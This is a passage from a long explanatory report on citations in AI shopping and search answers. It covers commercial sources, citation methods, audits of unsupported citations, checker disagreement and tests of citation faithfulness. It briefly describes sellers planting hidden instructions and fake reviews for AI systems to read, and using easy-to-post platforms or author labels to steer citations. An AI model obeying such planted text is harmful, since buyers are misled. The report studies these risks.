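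Some sellers go further and publish fake reviews or text meant to instruct the model. Martinez suggests four tests for telling fair optimization from manipulation: the facts stay true, the evidence is real, the page contains no hidden instructions, and the seller discloses its commercial interest. A reader who follows a citation may be able to check the first two with some effort, but would probably miss hidden instructions and could not detect an undisclosed commercial interest.

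### How often cited pages earn money from sales

In September 2026 GetCited, a Berlin agency, published a count of the commercial pages that AI assistants cite. GetCited sells placements in comparison articles on media sites so that assistants will recommend its clients, and a high count helps advertise that service. *86% of AI best-product answers cite a commercial source, GetCited finds* (Rijo, 2026) describes the method. GetCited and a research partner wrote 3,334 English questions, such as which payroll software to choose, and an analytics company put them to three AI systems in April. An automated browser then opened the cited pages and checked them for 22 markers of commercial content, such as affiliate disclosures and advertising labels.

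The final set contained 106,758 citations. Of these, 25.4% led to a page that disclosed an affiliate or paid relationship, and 86% of the answers cited at least one such page. Affiliate disclosures were the most common, at 21.4% of citations, followed by notices of partner content at 2.9% and advertising labels at no more than 1.8%.

| System | Citations that lead to a commercial page | Answers with at least one | Answers that rely mostly on them |
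|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 31.1% | 89% | 17% |
| Google AI Overviews | 23.6% | 77% | 10% |
| ChatGPT | 22.5% | 91% | 5% |

The 86% figure depends heavily on how many links an answer has. ChatGPT had the lowest share of commercial citations but the highest share of answers with at least one, because GetCited matched an average of 19 sources to each of its answers. An answer with only three links, each with a 22.5% chance of being commercial, would include a commercial page only about half the time. The 25.4% figure is therefore more informative, although the browser missed pages that hide or don't disclose their commercial ties and sometimes mistook ordinary phrases such as "employer-sponsored plans" for advertising labels.

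Academic researchers have studied the same kind of answer without GetCited's conflict of interest. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) took 117 product questions from real conversations with chatbots and asked each one three times. Editorial and review sites made up 57% of the websites that ChatGPT displayed, 45% of those in Gemini and only 25% of those in AI Overviews. Retailers and marketplaces supplied 18% of the websites in AI Overviews, and manufacturers and brands supplied 16%, so about a third belonged to businesses that make or sell products. A language model sorted the sites into types, and the researchers treat these shares as exploratory.

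The academic audit did not check which pages earn commissions. However, the website that ChatGPT displayed most often in that audit was TechRadar, and Rijo names TechRadar and Forbes Advisor as the leading sites in GetCited's affiliate group. Many of the "editorial" sources therefore probably earn money when readers buy.

Other studies use the marketing term "earned" for coverage in independent media and review outlets, as opposed to a brand's own pages. *Generative Engine Optimization* (2025) found that earned sources made up 93.5% of ChatGPT's citations and 87.3% of Claude's in one set of questions about brands. Gemini's share was 63.4%, and another 25.1% of its citations went to brands' own sites. *Navigating the Shift* (2026) found earned shares of 59% to 86% for questions from people considering their options. It gives forbes.com as an example of an earned source, but GetCited classes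 Forbes Advisor, a section of that site, as commercial. An outlet that is independent of the manufacturer can still profit from the sale, so answers with a high earned share may still cite sources that have a financial interest in what the reader buys.

A quick test by Northwestern University's Spiegel Research Center found a similar pattern. Brands controlled 47% of the sources in the AI Overviews it examined, and 84% of the earned sources were affiliate channels or publishers. The test combined those two groups, so it does not show how many of them received commissions.

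Another count makes the sources look far less commercial, partly because it treats companies' own content as "non-paid". MediaPost's *The AI Media Arena* reports that Muck Rack, a public relations software company, put 99% of cited links in that category, and that corporate blogs and other corporate content made up 24% of citations. A company doesn't pay anyone else to publish its own blog, but it uses the blog to promote itself.

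### Which sites are easy to get into

A seller that wants to appear in answers could publish on sites that assistants already cite. *Exposing Citation Vulnerabilities in Generative Engines* (Mochizuki, Komatsu and colleagues, 2025) classifies cited pages by their "content-injection barrier", meaning how hard it is to publish material with the publisher's authority. Social networks and personal blogs have a low barrier because anyone can register and post. News organisations and companies with an editorial process have a medium barrier, and universities and governments have a high one. The researchers asked about political parties in the United States and Japan, and put each party's official websites in a separate group of primary sources.

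In September 2025, low-barrier sites supplied 30.9% of Gemini's citations for the American questions and 19.9% for the Japanese ones. They supplied 7.2% of the OpenAI model's citations for the Japanese questions. *Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes* (Mochizuki and Noguchi, 2026) examined answers from May 2026 and found 12.9% and 17.2% for a newer Gemini model and at most 0.1% for GPT-5. Claude Sonnet 4 relied most on medium-barrier sites, which supplied 59.3% of its American citations. The results differ greatly between assistants, but the questions changed between the two studies, so the lower Gemini figures do not necessarily show an improvement.

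Applying these results to shopping requires some care. A party's official website is a good source for the party's position, and GPT-5 took 67% of its American citations from such sites. For headphones, the equivalent primary source is the manufacturer's website, which the seller controls completely. An assistant that replaced open platforms with primary sources would keep out anonymous promotion but let in more sales copy. Mochizuki and colleagues therefore recommend that answers about products also draw on reviews by others.

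An editorial process is also a weaker barrier for a seller with money. A manufacturer that could not persuade an editor to praise its headphones might still buy an article on the same site. Kourtellis and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Paid to Look Like Truth*, collected 186,000 advertising links over five months and found advertorials on one in three news websites, including CNN and The Guardian. Their legal disclaimers were often hard to recognise. GetCited's 2.9% figure for partner content could be too low, since its browser could count only the notices it recognised.

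Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, studied ten AI search platforms, including their product recommendations. They collected 17,211 citations and tested 22 publishing platforms linked to frequently cited or widely used sources. A newcomer could open an account and post on 15 of them with little or moderate difficulty. The researchers then published articles about a concept they had made up, and eight of the ten AI platforms cited them within a week. An invented concept has no competing pages, so a manufacturer would find it harder to get a post cited for a question about popular headphones. The researchers also bought one commercial GEO service, and an AI platform cited the posts it produced, which shows that such a service can work but not how often.

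*GEOHunter* (2026), which maps an active promotional network, explains that established platforms appeal to operators because AI systems already look for sources there, so operators don't have to build up their own websites.

### What a buyer can learn from the link

Citations are more useful for exposing this kind of influence than for exposing bid-weighted retrieval, where the operator's ranking favours whoever pays. If the assistant recommends the headphones and links to the manufacturer's website, the buyer can see that the source has an interest in the sale. The other three pages in the example are harder to judge from the link.

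| Page behind the recommendation | Name the buyer sees | Interest missing from the link |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's product page | The manufacturer | None, though the link does not show that an agency rewrote the page for AI systems |
| Magazine's list of the best headphones | The magazine | The commission on each sale |
| Advertorial | The news site | The manufacturer's fee |
| Marketing firm's post | The publishing platform or the account | The firm's client |

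A buyer who opens the magazine's list will often find a notice about commissions. The notice gives the buyer a reason to compare the advice with a source that earns nothing from the sale, because the magazine may have left out a better pair that no shop would pay a commission on. The advice may still be good if, for example, the magazine tested thirty pairs and chose the best. The assistant usually leaves the notice out when it summarises the list, so a buyer who reads only the summary isn't given that reason to check.

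The link helps only if the assistant displays it. When Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues used OpenAI's developer interface, each search returned 37 pages on average, but the answer cited only about three.

Outsiders can at least study the commercial ties of cited pages. GetCited could estimate how many of them earn commissions because their publishers disclose this publicly on the pages.

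## How citations are produced and checked against the source

Knowing who owns a cited page helps a buyer only if the page contains what the answer attributes to it. An AI system can choose which page to cite before, while or after it writes a sentence. The timing affects how often the page supports the sentence and what a reader can infer from the link.

### Four ways to add a citation

One method is to have the model answer from memory and find sources afterwards. Software splits the answer into statements, searches for each one and links the passage that matches it best. Gao, Yen and colleagues tested this with GPT-3.5 Turbo in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (2023), as part of ALCE, a widely used benchmark for scoring citations. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, the cited passages fully supported 27% of the statements, compared with 74% when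 the model read five passages first and cited them as it wrote. The answers from memory were almost as accurate, but they often resembled none of the retrieved passages, so the software had no suitable passage to link.

When a system writes an answer first and finds sources afterward, this guarantees only that each linked page exists and resembles the statement it is cited for. The citation may be correct, but it cannot faithfully show what the statement was based on, because the model wrote the answer without the page as input.

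Many systems retrieve documents before the model writes, but still add the citations in a separate pass. The model reads the documents and writes a draft without links, and the second pass compares each sentence with the documents. This pass can also correct mistakes. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, built a tool that works on answers that already have citations:

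1. A small model checks whether the cited passage supports the sentence.
2. If it does not, a keyword search proposes another of the retrieved passages.
3. The small model checks that passage too, and the tool moves the link if the passage supports the sentence.
4. Otherwise the tool marks the citation as unverified and leaves the sentence for a person to review.

This method can at least ensure that every link leads to a document the model had in its context. If the checker is reliable, the document also supports the sentence. But a corrected link may be less faithful than the one it replaced, because the tool looks for a passage that supports the sentence, whether or not the model used that passage to write it.

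The model can also write the answer and the citations together. The system numbers the documents and instructs the model to put a document's number after each statement, often with an example or two. The model generates these numbers the same way it generates words, one token at a time. Software can make sure that each number belongs to a real document and fill in the web address, which rules out invented links, but nothing in the procedure ensures that the cited document contains the statement.

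In the last method, the system selects passages first and then writes from them. Slobodkin and colleagues called a version of this "attribute first, then generate" in 2024. If software copies the selected passages from the page, readers can be sure the quoted words are there, and they can check a sentence against a few lines instead of a whole article. According to *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's Citations API, a tool for software developers, gives the exact position of the cited text in the source.

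A sentence written from an exact quotation can still be wrong, because the model may add something from memory or the extract may leave out an important qualification. Gao and colleagues tried a rough version of this method, in which GPT-3.5 Turbo extracted snippets from the retrieved passages and then wrote from those. On ASQA, 65% of the statements were fully supported, compared with 74% for the model that read whole passages.

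A reader usually cannot tell which method produced a link. The same small number or icon may mark a passage the model used to write the sentence, or a page the system found afterwards.

### Recall and precision

ALCE measures citation recall, which is how many statements are fully supported by the pages they cite, and citation precision, which is how many of the citations are useful.

The ALCE benchmark checks citations with an entailment test, in which a language model judges whether a hypothesis follows from a premise. ALCE uses a model called TRUE, with the cited text as the premise and the statement as the hypothesis. For example, "the battery lasts 30 hours" entails "the battery lasts more than a day", but "the battery is excellent" does not entail it.

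Let $s_i$ be a statement, $C_i$ the set of passages it cites, and $\phi(\text{premise}, \text{hypothesis})$ the result of the test, which is 1 for entailment and 0 otherwise. The statement has a recall of 1 if it cites at least one passage and

$$\phi(\mathrm{concat}(C_i), s_i) = 1,$$

where "concat" means that the passages are joined into one text. Otherwise its recall is 0. The recall of the answer is the average over its statements.

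A citation *c* is irrelevant if it does not support the statement alone and the other citations support it without *c*:

$$\phi(c, s_i) = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \phi(\mathrm{concat}(C_i \setminus \{c\}), s_i) = 1.$$

A citation has a precision of 1 if its statement has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant. The answer's precision is the average over all its citations.

Here is an invented answer about the headphones, with four statements and six citations.

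| Statement | Pages cited | What the pages contain | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The battery lasts 30 hours. | 1 | Page 1 gives this figure | 1 | Page 1: 1 |
| They weigh 250 grams and fold flat. | 1 and 2 | Page 1 gives only the weight, page 2 only the folding | 1 | Page 1: 1; page 2: 1 |
| They cost $179. | 2 and 3 | Page 3 gives the price, page 2 does not | 1 | Page 2: 0; page 3: 1 |
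| They stay comfortable on a ten-hour flight. | 4 | Page 4 mentions only soft ear pads | 0 | Page 4: 0 |

Three of the four statements are fully supported, so recall is 75%. Four of the six citations count as useful, so precision is 67%. If the second statement did not cite page 2, it would no longer be fully supported, and recall would fall to 50%. Precision would fall to 40%, because a citation counts as useful only if its statement is fully supported.

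Precision can also penalise a reasonable citation. Suppose page 1 gave the weight and also mentioned that the headphones fold. The link to page 2 would then score 0, even though page 2 is a second source for half of the statement. *ALiiCE* (2024) describes this problem in answers to ALCE's questions. It also found that several long passages joined together can exceed the entailment model's input limit, so the test may miss the evidence.

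Gao and colleagues found that the automatic test matched human judgments on 85% of recall decisions and 78% of precision decisions. That is good enough for comparing systems on those questions, but less so for judging whether a particular citation is wrong.

Neither score measures whether the cited page is accurate or independent. Gao and colleagues note that a system could get nearly perfect citation scores by copying the top search result and citing it, so they measure fluency and correctness separately to catch this.

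### Citing while writing or afterwards

*Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared systems that cite as they write with systems that add citations to a finished text. The comparison used four datasets and, for nearly all the methods, the same small model, Llama 3.1 8B. One dataset was FEVER, a collection of short factual claims with known evidence. The systems that cite as they write had to produce each claim together with a citation, while the others were given the claim and only had to find a citation for it.

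| Method | Correctness on FEVER | Coverage on FEVER |
|---|---|---|
| While writing, with step-by-step reasoning | 94% | 27% |
| While writing, ordinary RAG | 77% | 70% |
| Afterwards, ordinary RAG | 67% | 75% |
| Afterwards, with repeated searching and checking | 77% | 74% |

"Correctness" here combines the precision and recall of the citations, measured against the evidence listed in the dataset, so a citation to a good page counts as wrong if the page isn't on the list. Coverage is the share of the listed evidence that appears in the response.

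Saxena and colleagues conclude that citing while writing is more precise but less complete than citing afterwards. They base this on the first and last rows, but those methods differ in more than timing. When both use ordinary RAG, the trade-off is much smaller. Citing while writing then gains 10 points in correctness and loses 5 in coverage. Retrieval mattered more than timing. Without it, the systems that cite while writing reached only 27% correctness on FEVER.

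Some of the results are hard to reconcile. The researchers define recall and coverage in almost the same words, yet the first method in the table had a recall of 88% and a coverage of 27%. They also report that retrieval improved citations on every dataset, but on ALCE's questions it lowered the correctness of citing afterwards from 88% to 34%. The exact figures therefore deserve less weight than the general finding that neither order is best for everything.

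For high-stakes uses, Saxena and colleagues recommend adding citations after the answer has been written. This is more useful for checking a claim than for tracing where the advice came from.

### Error rates in deployed systems

In 2023 Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang had people check the citations of commercial AI search engines, and found that the citations fully supported only 51.5% of statements. People still quote the figure, although the systems tested are long out of date.

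In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) audited ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Perplexity. They took 11,200 questions from 28 expert forums on Stack Exchange, choosing subjects where companies have a reason to influence the answers. They asked every model every question in March and April 2026, downloaded the cited pages where they could, and had GPT-4o mini judge 761,495 citations.

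The judge compared each citing passage with its source and labeled the passage supported, amplified (an important qualification is missing), contradicted, misattributed (the source is only loosely related), or fabricated (the source supports none of it). Overall, 30.6% of the citations were misattributed or fabricated, ranging from 12.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 44.9% for the worst model. The 30.6% excludes contradicted citations, such as one that reverses a review's verdict, because the researchers counted only cases in which the source does not contain the claim in any form.

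Differences between companies may partly come from how the researchers matched text to citations. Anthropic and Google returned the text that belongs to each citation, but for OpenAI, xAI and Perplexity the researchers took two sentences around each link. The second sentence may have had nothing to do with the source, which would make those companies' citations look worse.

Seo and colleagues also judged whether each source was of a suitable type for its subject. A personal blog might be fine for a recipe but not for medical advice. They found that 27.1% of citations failed this test, and models whose sources usually supported their claims often did badly on it. GPT-5 had unsuitable sources in 8.0% of its citations and unsupported claims in 42.3%, while the figures for Claude Haiku 4.5 were 30.1% and 12.3%. All ten models reached the same conclusion on a medical question about vitamin A in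 fish oil, but they cited different kinds of sources. Anthropic's models cited the US National Institutes of Health, while Perplexity's and Google's cited marketing blogs that mostly didn't support the text.

The suitability measure is of little use for the headphones question because a manufacturer's page about its own headphones cannot fail it. The researchers scored each combination of subject and source type from 1 to 5 and counted 1 and 2 as failures, but they gave shopping pages at least 3. They separately measured whether a page's purpose conflicts with the question, such as when a promotional page is cited for a factual question, and 5.1% of citations failed that test.

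At least one misleading citation appeared in 96% of the worst model's responses and 71% of the best model's. The paper claims that up to 96% of users encounter one, but the figure is a share of responses. The share rises with the number of links in each answer, as does GetCited's count of answers that cite a commercial page.

Onweller and colleagues at the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers tested 14 models as deep research agents, which run many searches and then write a long report. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and more than 80% of the cited pages were on the right topic, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims attributed to them. Readers who check only that a link opens and the page looks relevant would miss most of these errors.

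When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers suspect that the models confuse facts from different sources when they have read too many.

Part of the effect could come from how the researchers assigned claims to citations. If a passage had one link at the end, they treated every earlier sentence without a link as relying on the linked page. Longer reports might well contain more such sentences. The researchers also cut pages to 5,000 characters when checking relevance, and do not specify whether they used the full page when checking facts.

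Other audits of research agents have found fewer errors. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that, in the 2025 benchmark DeepResearch Bench, the cited page supported the claim in 78% of cases for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search. But the best system on a 2026 benchmark based on tasks from Perplexity's users scored 65% for citation quality.

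In biomedicine, *OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined 4,863 citations by AI agents. Only 0.7% led to a paper or trial that did not exist, but 15.9% of the rest did not support the claim. The judge assessing support read only titles and abstracts, so it may have rejected some citations that were supported later in the paper.

| Audit | Systems | Citations or claims without support | Text that the judge read |
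|---|---|---|---|
| Seo and colleagues | Ten search assistants | 12% to 45% | Downloaded page |
| Onweller and colleagues | Eleven commercial models as research agents | 23% to 61% | Downloaded page, possibly shortened |
| DeepResearch Bench | Research agents in 2025 | 6% to 22% | Cited page |
| *OpenBioRQ* | Biomedical agents | 16% | Title and abstract |

The table cannot be used to rank the companies, because the audits used different questions and all the models they name now have successors. It does support the fairly safe conclusion that systems that search now rarely invent sources but still often cite real sources that don't support the text. The measured rate of these unsupported citations depends heavily on who or what checks them.

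### Why automatic checkers disagree

People cannot check hundreds of thousands of citations, so all four audits relied on language models or similar software. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein, June 2026) tested whether an automatic scorer that works on one set of answers also works on another. It compared eight scorers with human judgments using the AUROC, the probability that a scorer gives a randomly chosen supported statement a higher score than a randomly chosen unsupported one. A perfect scorer gets 1, and guessing gets 0.5.

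| Scorer | AttributedQA (short claims) | LFQA (long answers) |
|---|---|---|
| General entailment model | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| BERTScore, which measures similarity of wording and meaning | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| MiniCheck, a model built to check claims against sources | 0.88 | 0.85 |

The entailment model was the best of the eight scorers on the short claims in AttributedQA but little better than guessing on the long answers in LFQA. Validating a scorer on one dataset therefore does not show that it will work on another. None of the eight was close to the best on every dataset.

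Length alone does not explain the failure, because the same entailment model was the best scorer on another set of long answers, and letting it read twice as much text on LFQA made no difference. Choosing the scorer with the best average on other datasets did not help either. When Ding and colleagues tried this, their choice fell 0.17 short of the best available scorer on the new dataset, while always using MiniCheck fell only 0.04 short.

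A large language model used as a judge avoided the worst failures, but it cost about a hundred times as much, gave different results on different runs, and did not always perform best. Ding and colleagues therefore advise testing any checker on the kind of answer it will judge. The audit by Seo and colleagues is fairly strong by that standard, because they compared GPT-4o mini with three people on 200 citations from the audit and found close agreement. Onweller and colleagues adjusted their judge after reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions, but do not report how often it agreed with people.

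The measured share of unsupported citations can vary severalfold depending on the checker. Goo and colleagues applied five checkers to the same answers from scientific research assistants and found shares ranging from about 3% to 18%. For any one set of answers, the strictest checker gave three to six times the rate of the most lenient. The checkers also disagreed about which citations were bad. In comparisons between three of them, 60% to 80% of the citations that one checker flagged had passed another. The error rate also rose severalfold when checkers read only the beginning of a source.

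Goo and colleagues attribute most of the higher rates to false alarms. On a test set with human labels, the strictest checker accepted only 25% of the citations that people considered supported. It cannot have been this strict with the research assistants' answers, because rejecting three quarters of good citations would mean flagging most of a mostly good set, and it flagged at most 18%. Its error rate evidently changed with the material, which is the problem Ding and colleagues found.

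One response is to accept that the checker is imperfect and limit how many errors get past it. Goo and colleagues collect citations that people have labelled unsupported and sort them by the checker's score. With *n* such examples and a tolerated miss rate of *α*, they set the threshold at the score in position

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

counting from the lowest, and flag every new citation at or below that score. With 99 examples and a tolerated miss rate of 10%, the threshold is the 90th score. A new unsupported citation then has at least a 90% chance of being caught, provided that it comes from the same kind of material as the examples.

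That condition is hard to meet. Goo and colleagues set the threshold with easy examples, in which the cited passage was a different part of the paper. The threshold then caught 90% of similar errors but only 37% of harder ones, in which the passage was on the right topic but did not support the claim. The last statement in the invented answer is one of these harder errors, since a page about soft ear pads is related to comfort on long flights.

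An automatic citation checker becomes less informative once a system uses it to choose answers. Gao and colleagues had the model write four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest automatic score for citation recall. In the sample that people also judged, the automatic score rose by 8.6 points, but the human score rose by only 4.6. An operator that trained its assistant to satisfy one checker could therefore report about twice the improvement that readers saw.

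### How an author label changes the citations

Models' citations can also be unreliable because they depend on more than the documents' contents. In *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, Abolghasemi, Azzopardi and colleagues (2024) tested whether information about a document's author affects what a model cites. They gave GPT-4, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B questions with several retrieved documents, only one of which contained the answer. In some runs, each document had a label saying whether its author was a human or a language model. The researchers measured how often the models cited the right document and how many wrong ones they cited.

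The models cited better when the right document was labelled as human-written and the others as AI-written than when the labels were reversed. The difference was 3 to 18 percentage points, depending on the model, the dataset and the measure. The labels had this effect whether or not they were true. In one test, all the documents were the original human-written texts and only the labels changed. Llama 3's precision was 57% when the right document had the human label and 46% when the labels were reversed. For GPT-4, the figures were 69% and 66%.

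These are old models, and newer ones may respond differently. The researchers also did not test labels such as "independent expert" or "sponsored", which would matter more for shopping. They warn that someone could attract citations by adding authorship information to their own documents. A manufacturer could put a reviewer's name at the top of its sales page at almost no cost. An operator controls the labels on every document in the context, so it could shift citations towards a partner's pages without changing their text or raising their ranking.

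## Whether the cited source shaped the answer

A citation can be unfaithful even when its source fully supports the answer, because the model may have answered from memory and then cited a page that happens to agree. Researchers call this post-rationalization.

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, the published version of the paper that separated correct citations from faithful ones, set three conditions for a faithful citation:

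1. The system retrieved the document.
2. The document supports the claim.
3. The document causally affected the claim.

The retrieval log shows whether the first condition is met, and entailment checks test the second imperfectly. Nobody can observe the third directly, so Wallat and colleagues proposed two tests that every faithful citation should pass, though passing both does not prove that a citation is faithful. If someone changes the relevant information in the cited document, the model should write something else or rely on other evidence, including its own memory. If someone adds irrelevant documents and the answer stays the same, the citations should stay the same too.

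### Planting a phrase in the wrong document

Wallat and colleagues ran only the test with irrelevant material. They used Command-R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that the company Cohere trained to answer from documents with citations, and 1,444 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real questions that Wikipedia can answer. The experiment had four steps:

1. The model answered each question from five Wikipedia passages. It attached each citation to particular words, typically a phrase of about four tokens such as an actor's name.
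2. The researchers copied one of these phrases to the end of a document that the model had not cited for it.
3. The model answered the question again with the altered document in its context.
4. The researchers checked whether the model now cited the altered document for the phrase.

One question was who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*. The model answered "Carl Weathers" and cited two passages. The researchers then added the name to the end of an article about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address, and the model cited that article as well.

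| Document that received the phrase | New answers that repeated the phrase | Of these, answers that cited the altered document | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random document from another question | 936 | 116 | 12% |
| Relevant document that the model had not cited | 476 | 273 | 57% |
| Document that the model had cited for another statement | 525 | 290 | 55% |

A stray name rarely misled the model when it appeared in an unrelated article, but did so more than half the time when the article was on the right topic. This is consistent with the model already having an answer and then looking for a plausible page that contains its words.

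The paper's summary says "up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness", but the 57% is how often a trap worked in one condition. The experiment did not measure what share of Command-R+'s ordinary citations are unfaithful. The percentages leave out the 30% to 37% of trials in which the new answer no longer contained the phrase. Counting those trials as failed traps would make the rates 9%, 39% and 35%.

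Citing an altered document would be reasonable if it still contained enough information to support the claim, as some might have. To check, Wallat and colleagues gave the model only the altered document. The model produced the original phrase in 14% to 21% of cases, compared with roughly 30% to 40% when it received documents it had originally cited. They concluded that most of the altered documents did not contain the claim. But the rate for the original sources is also surprisingly low, which suggests that the model's answers vary a good deal for reasons unrelated to the planted phrase.

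There are other reasons for caution. The researchers tested only one model, Command-R+, in a version compressed to 4 bits per parameter. The phrases were often too short to contain a claim. The model also cited an average of three documents for each phrase, so it could add a link without dropping a better one.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment under stricter rules. Their main model, the much smaller open-weight Qwen2.5-7B, had to end every sentence with exactly one citation, so a planted phrase succeeded only if the model dropped its original source. In one case, the model named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article about him. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited that summary instead.

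When Khan and Bhuyan planted phrases in relevant but uncited passages, the citation moved in 14.0% of cases on Natural Questions. The rates were 14.8% and 9.1% on two other sets of Wikipedia-based questions, but only 2.9% on a set built from general web text. That last set is closer to what an assistant reads when it searches the web, but the answers in it were also longer, and Khan and Bhuyan cannot tell whether the type of text or the length of the answers lowered the rate. The one-citation rule probably explains part of the gap between these rates and the 57% for Command-R+.

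Khan and Bhuyan also added a control, in which the model sees the same context without the planted phrase. This matters most for documents that an answer already cites elsewhere. Without planting, 100% of those documents had a citation somewhere in the answer, and after planting 79% to 90% still did, so the high rate after planting is not evidence that the phrase attracted citations. Wallat and colleagues counted only citations attached to the phrase itself, so their 55% does not include citations elsewhere in the answer.

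Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that both experiments can be interpreted differently. Once the phrase is in the document, a model instructed to answer only from the passages might cite the document simply to follow that instruction. They did not check the cases by hand to see how often this explanation fits.

They also tested whether models trained to search and answer correctly learn to cite faithfully. They used three search agents built from the same Qwen model by reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model when its final answer was right. None of the three cited more faithfully than the original model, and one did slightly worse on the web questions. The test would probably have detected a change of seven percentage points or more. The agents did not run their own searches in this test, so the training might still improve citations in normal use. But the reward did not depend on citing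 the right page, and a company that trains its assistant only for correct answers should not expect its citations to improve too.

### Changing the fact

In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) came close to running the test that Wallat and colleagues left out. They found a number, often a year, that appeared in both the answer and the retrieved passages, replaced it throughout the passages with a false one, and asked the question again. If the model gives the false number, it must have taken it from the passages. If it repeats the original, it is presumably relying on memory.

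When the passages stated that the first iPhone came out in 1967, Qwen2.5-7B answered 1967 and cited them, so the citation was faithful even though the answer was absurd. When asked about the film *Smokey and the Bandit*, the same model kept the correct year, 1977, and cited three passages, although the retrieved text had been changed to say 1952.

The share of answers from memory ranged from 1.2% for the smallest Qwen model to 13.3% for the largest, with 14 billion parameters. It was 15.7% for Llama 3.1 8B, so model family mattered at least as much as size. In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of the claims from memory carried a citation, about the same as for claims from the passages, so a citation next to a number gives readers almost no indication of whether the number came from the passages or from memory.

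These rates depend on how believable the false number is. Qwen2.5-7B answered from memory 4.6% of the time when Abbas and colleagues shifted a date by two to five years, and 16.3% of the time when they shifted it by more than a century. Rejecting an impossible date is reasonable, and a model that does so may well have relied on the passage before it was altered. In about a quarter of cases, the largest Qwen model gave both the false number and the true one, with a comment that the source looked wrong.

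Small mistakes in the set-up can also have large effects. At first the researchers changed the numbers in the passages but not in their titles, so a model could still read the year in the title "2016 Summer Olympics". Correcting this cut the measured rates roughly in half.

These findings all concern numbers, mostly in questions about established facts. The models were also much smaller than the ones behind commercial assistants. Shopping answers probably combine retrieved text and what the model learned in training in different proportions. A model is unlikely to have learned this week's price in training, but it may well have learned that a brand has a good reputation.

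### Measuring influence by removing documents

These experiments classify each citation as faithful or not, but a document can affect an answer only slightly. Context attribution measures how much each retrieved document changed the answer, usually by removing documents and comparing the results. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes this from finding pages that support a statement. If a model misreads a review and writes something false, no page supports the sentence, but context attribution can still identify the review.

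All the methods below use a value, *v*(*S*), that measures how likely the model is to give its answer when it receives only the documents in *S*. Researchers usually keep the original answer fixed and compute the probability of its exact words, which takes much less computation than generating new answers. For a shopping question, *v*(*S*) could instead be the probability that the model names a particular product.

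The simplest method is leave-one-out. If *D* is the full set of documents, the score of document *j* is

$$v(D) - v(D \setminus \{j\}),$$

the drop in value when *j* alone is missing.

Suppose a model has three documents. Reviews A and B recommend the same headphones for the same reasons, and C is irrelevant. The model names the headphones with a probability of 0.9 if it has A, B or both, and 0.1 if it has neither. Leave-one-out scores each document by how much the probability falls without it. Without A, the model still has B, so the probability stays at 0.9 and A scores zero. B scores zero for the same reason. A and B therefore get the same score as the irrelevant document, even though together they raised the probability from 0.1 to 0.9.

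Shapley values, which come from game theory, avoid this problem. Imagine adding the documents to the context one at a time, in random order, and crediting each with the increase it causes. A document's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders:

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|D|-|S|-1)!}{|D|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The sum runs over every set *S* of documents that could already be in the context when *j* is added, and the fraction is the probability that exactly those documents are there. The calculation for review A is short.

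| Already in the context | Probability | Value before A | Value after A | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/3 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.267 |
| B | 1/6 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| C | 1/6 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.133 |
| B and C | 1/3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

The contributions add up to 0.4. B also gets 0.4 and C gets zero, so the three scores sum to 0.8, which is the full increase the documents produced.

An exact calculation takes more computation than ordinary leave-one-out because it needs a value for every possible subset of the documents. Three documents have 8 subsets, ten have 1,024 and twenty have more than a million, while leave-one-out needs only 21 evaluations for twenty documents.

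ContextCite is a compromise between the two:

1. It draws random subsets of the context, keeping or dropping each source with equal probability. A source is usually a single sentence.
2. For each subset, it computes the probability *p* of the original answer and converts it to log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which can take any value and so suits a linear model better.
3. It fits a linear model that predicts this number from the sources present. The fitting method, called LASSO, pushes the weights of unimportant sources to zero.
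4. The remaining weights are the attribution scores.

Usually only a few sources matter for any one statement, so a small number of subsets is often enough. In one example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, 32 subsets were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

A linear model adds up the effects of its sources, so it cannot represent a case where either of two reviews is enough. Fitting it to all eight subsets of the headphones example, without the LASSO step, gives A and B equal weights and C none. The model predicts a probability of 25% with neither review, 75% with one and 96% with both, while the true figures are 10%, 90% and 90%. It ranks the documents correctly, but its predictions for individual subsets can be far from the true figures.

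### How well the scores work

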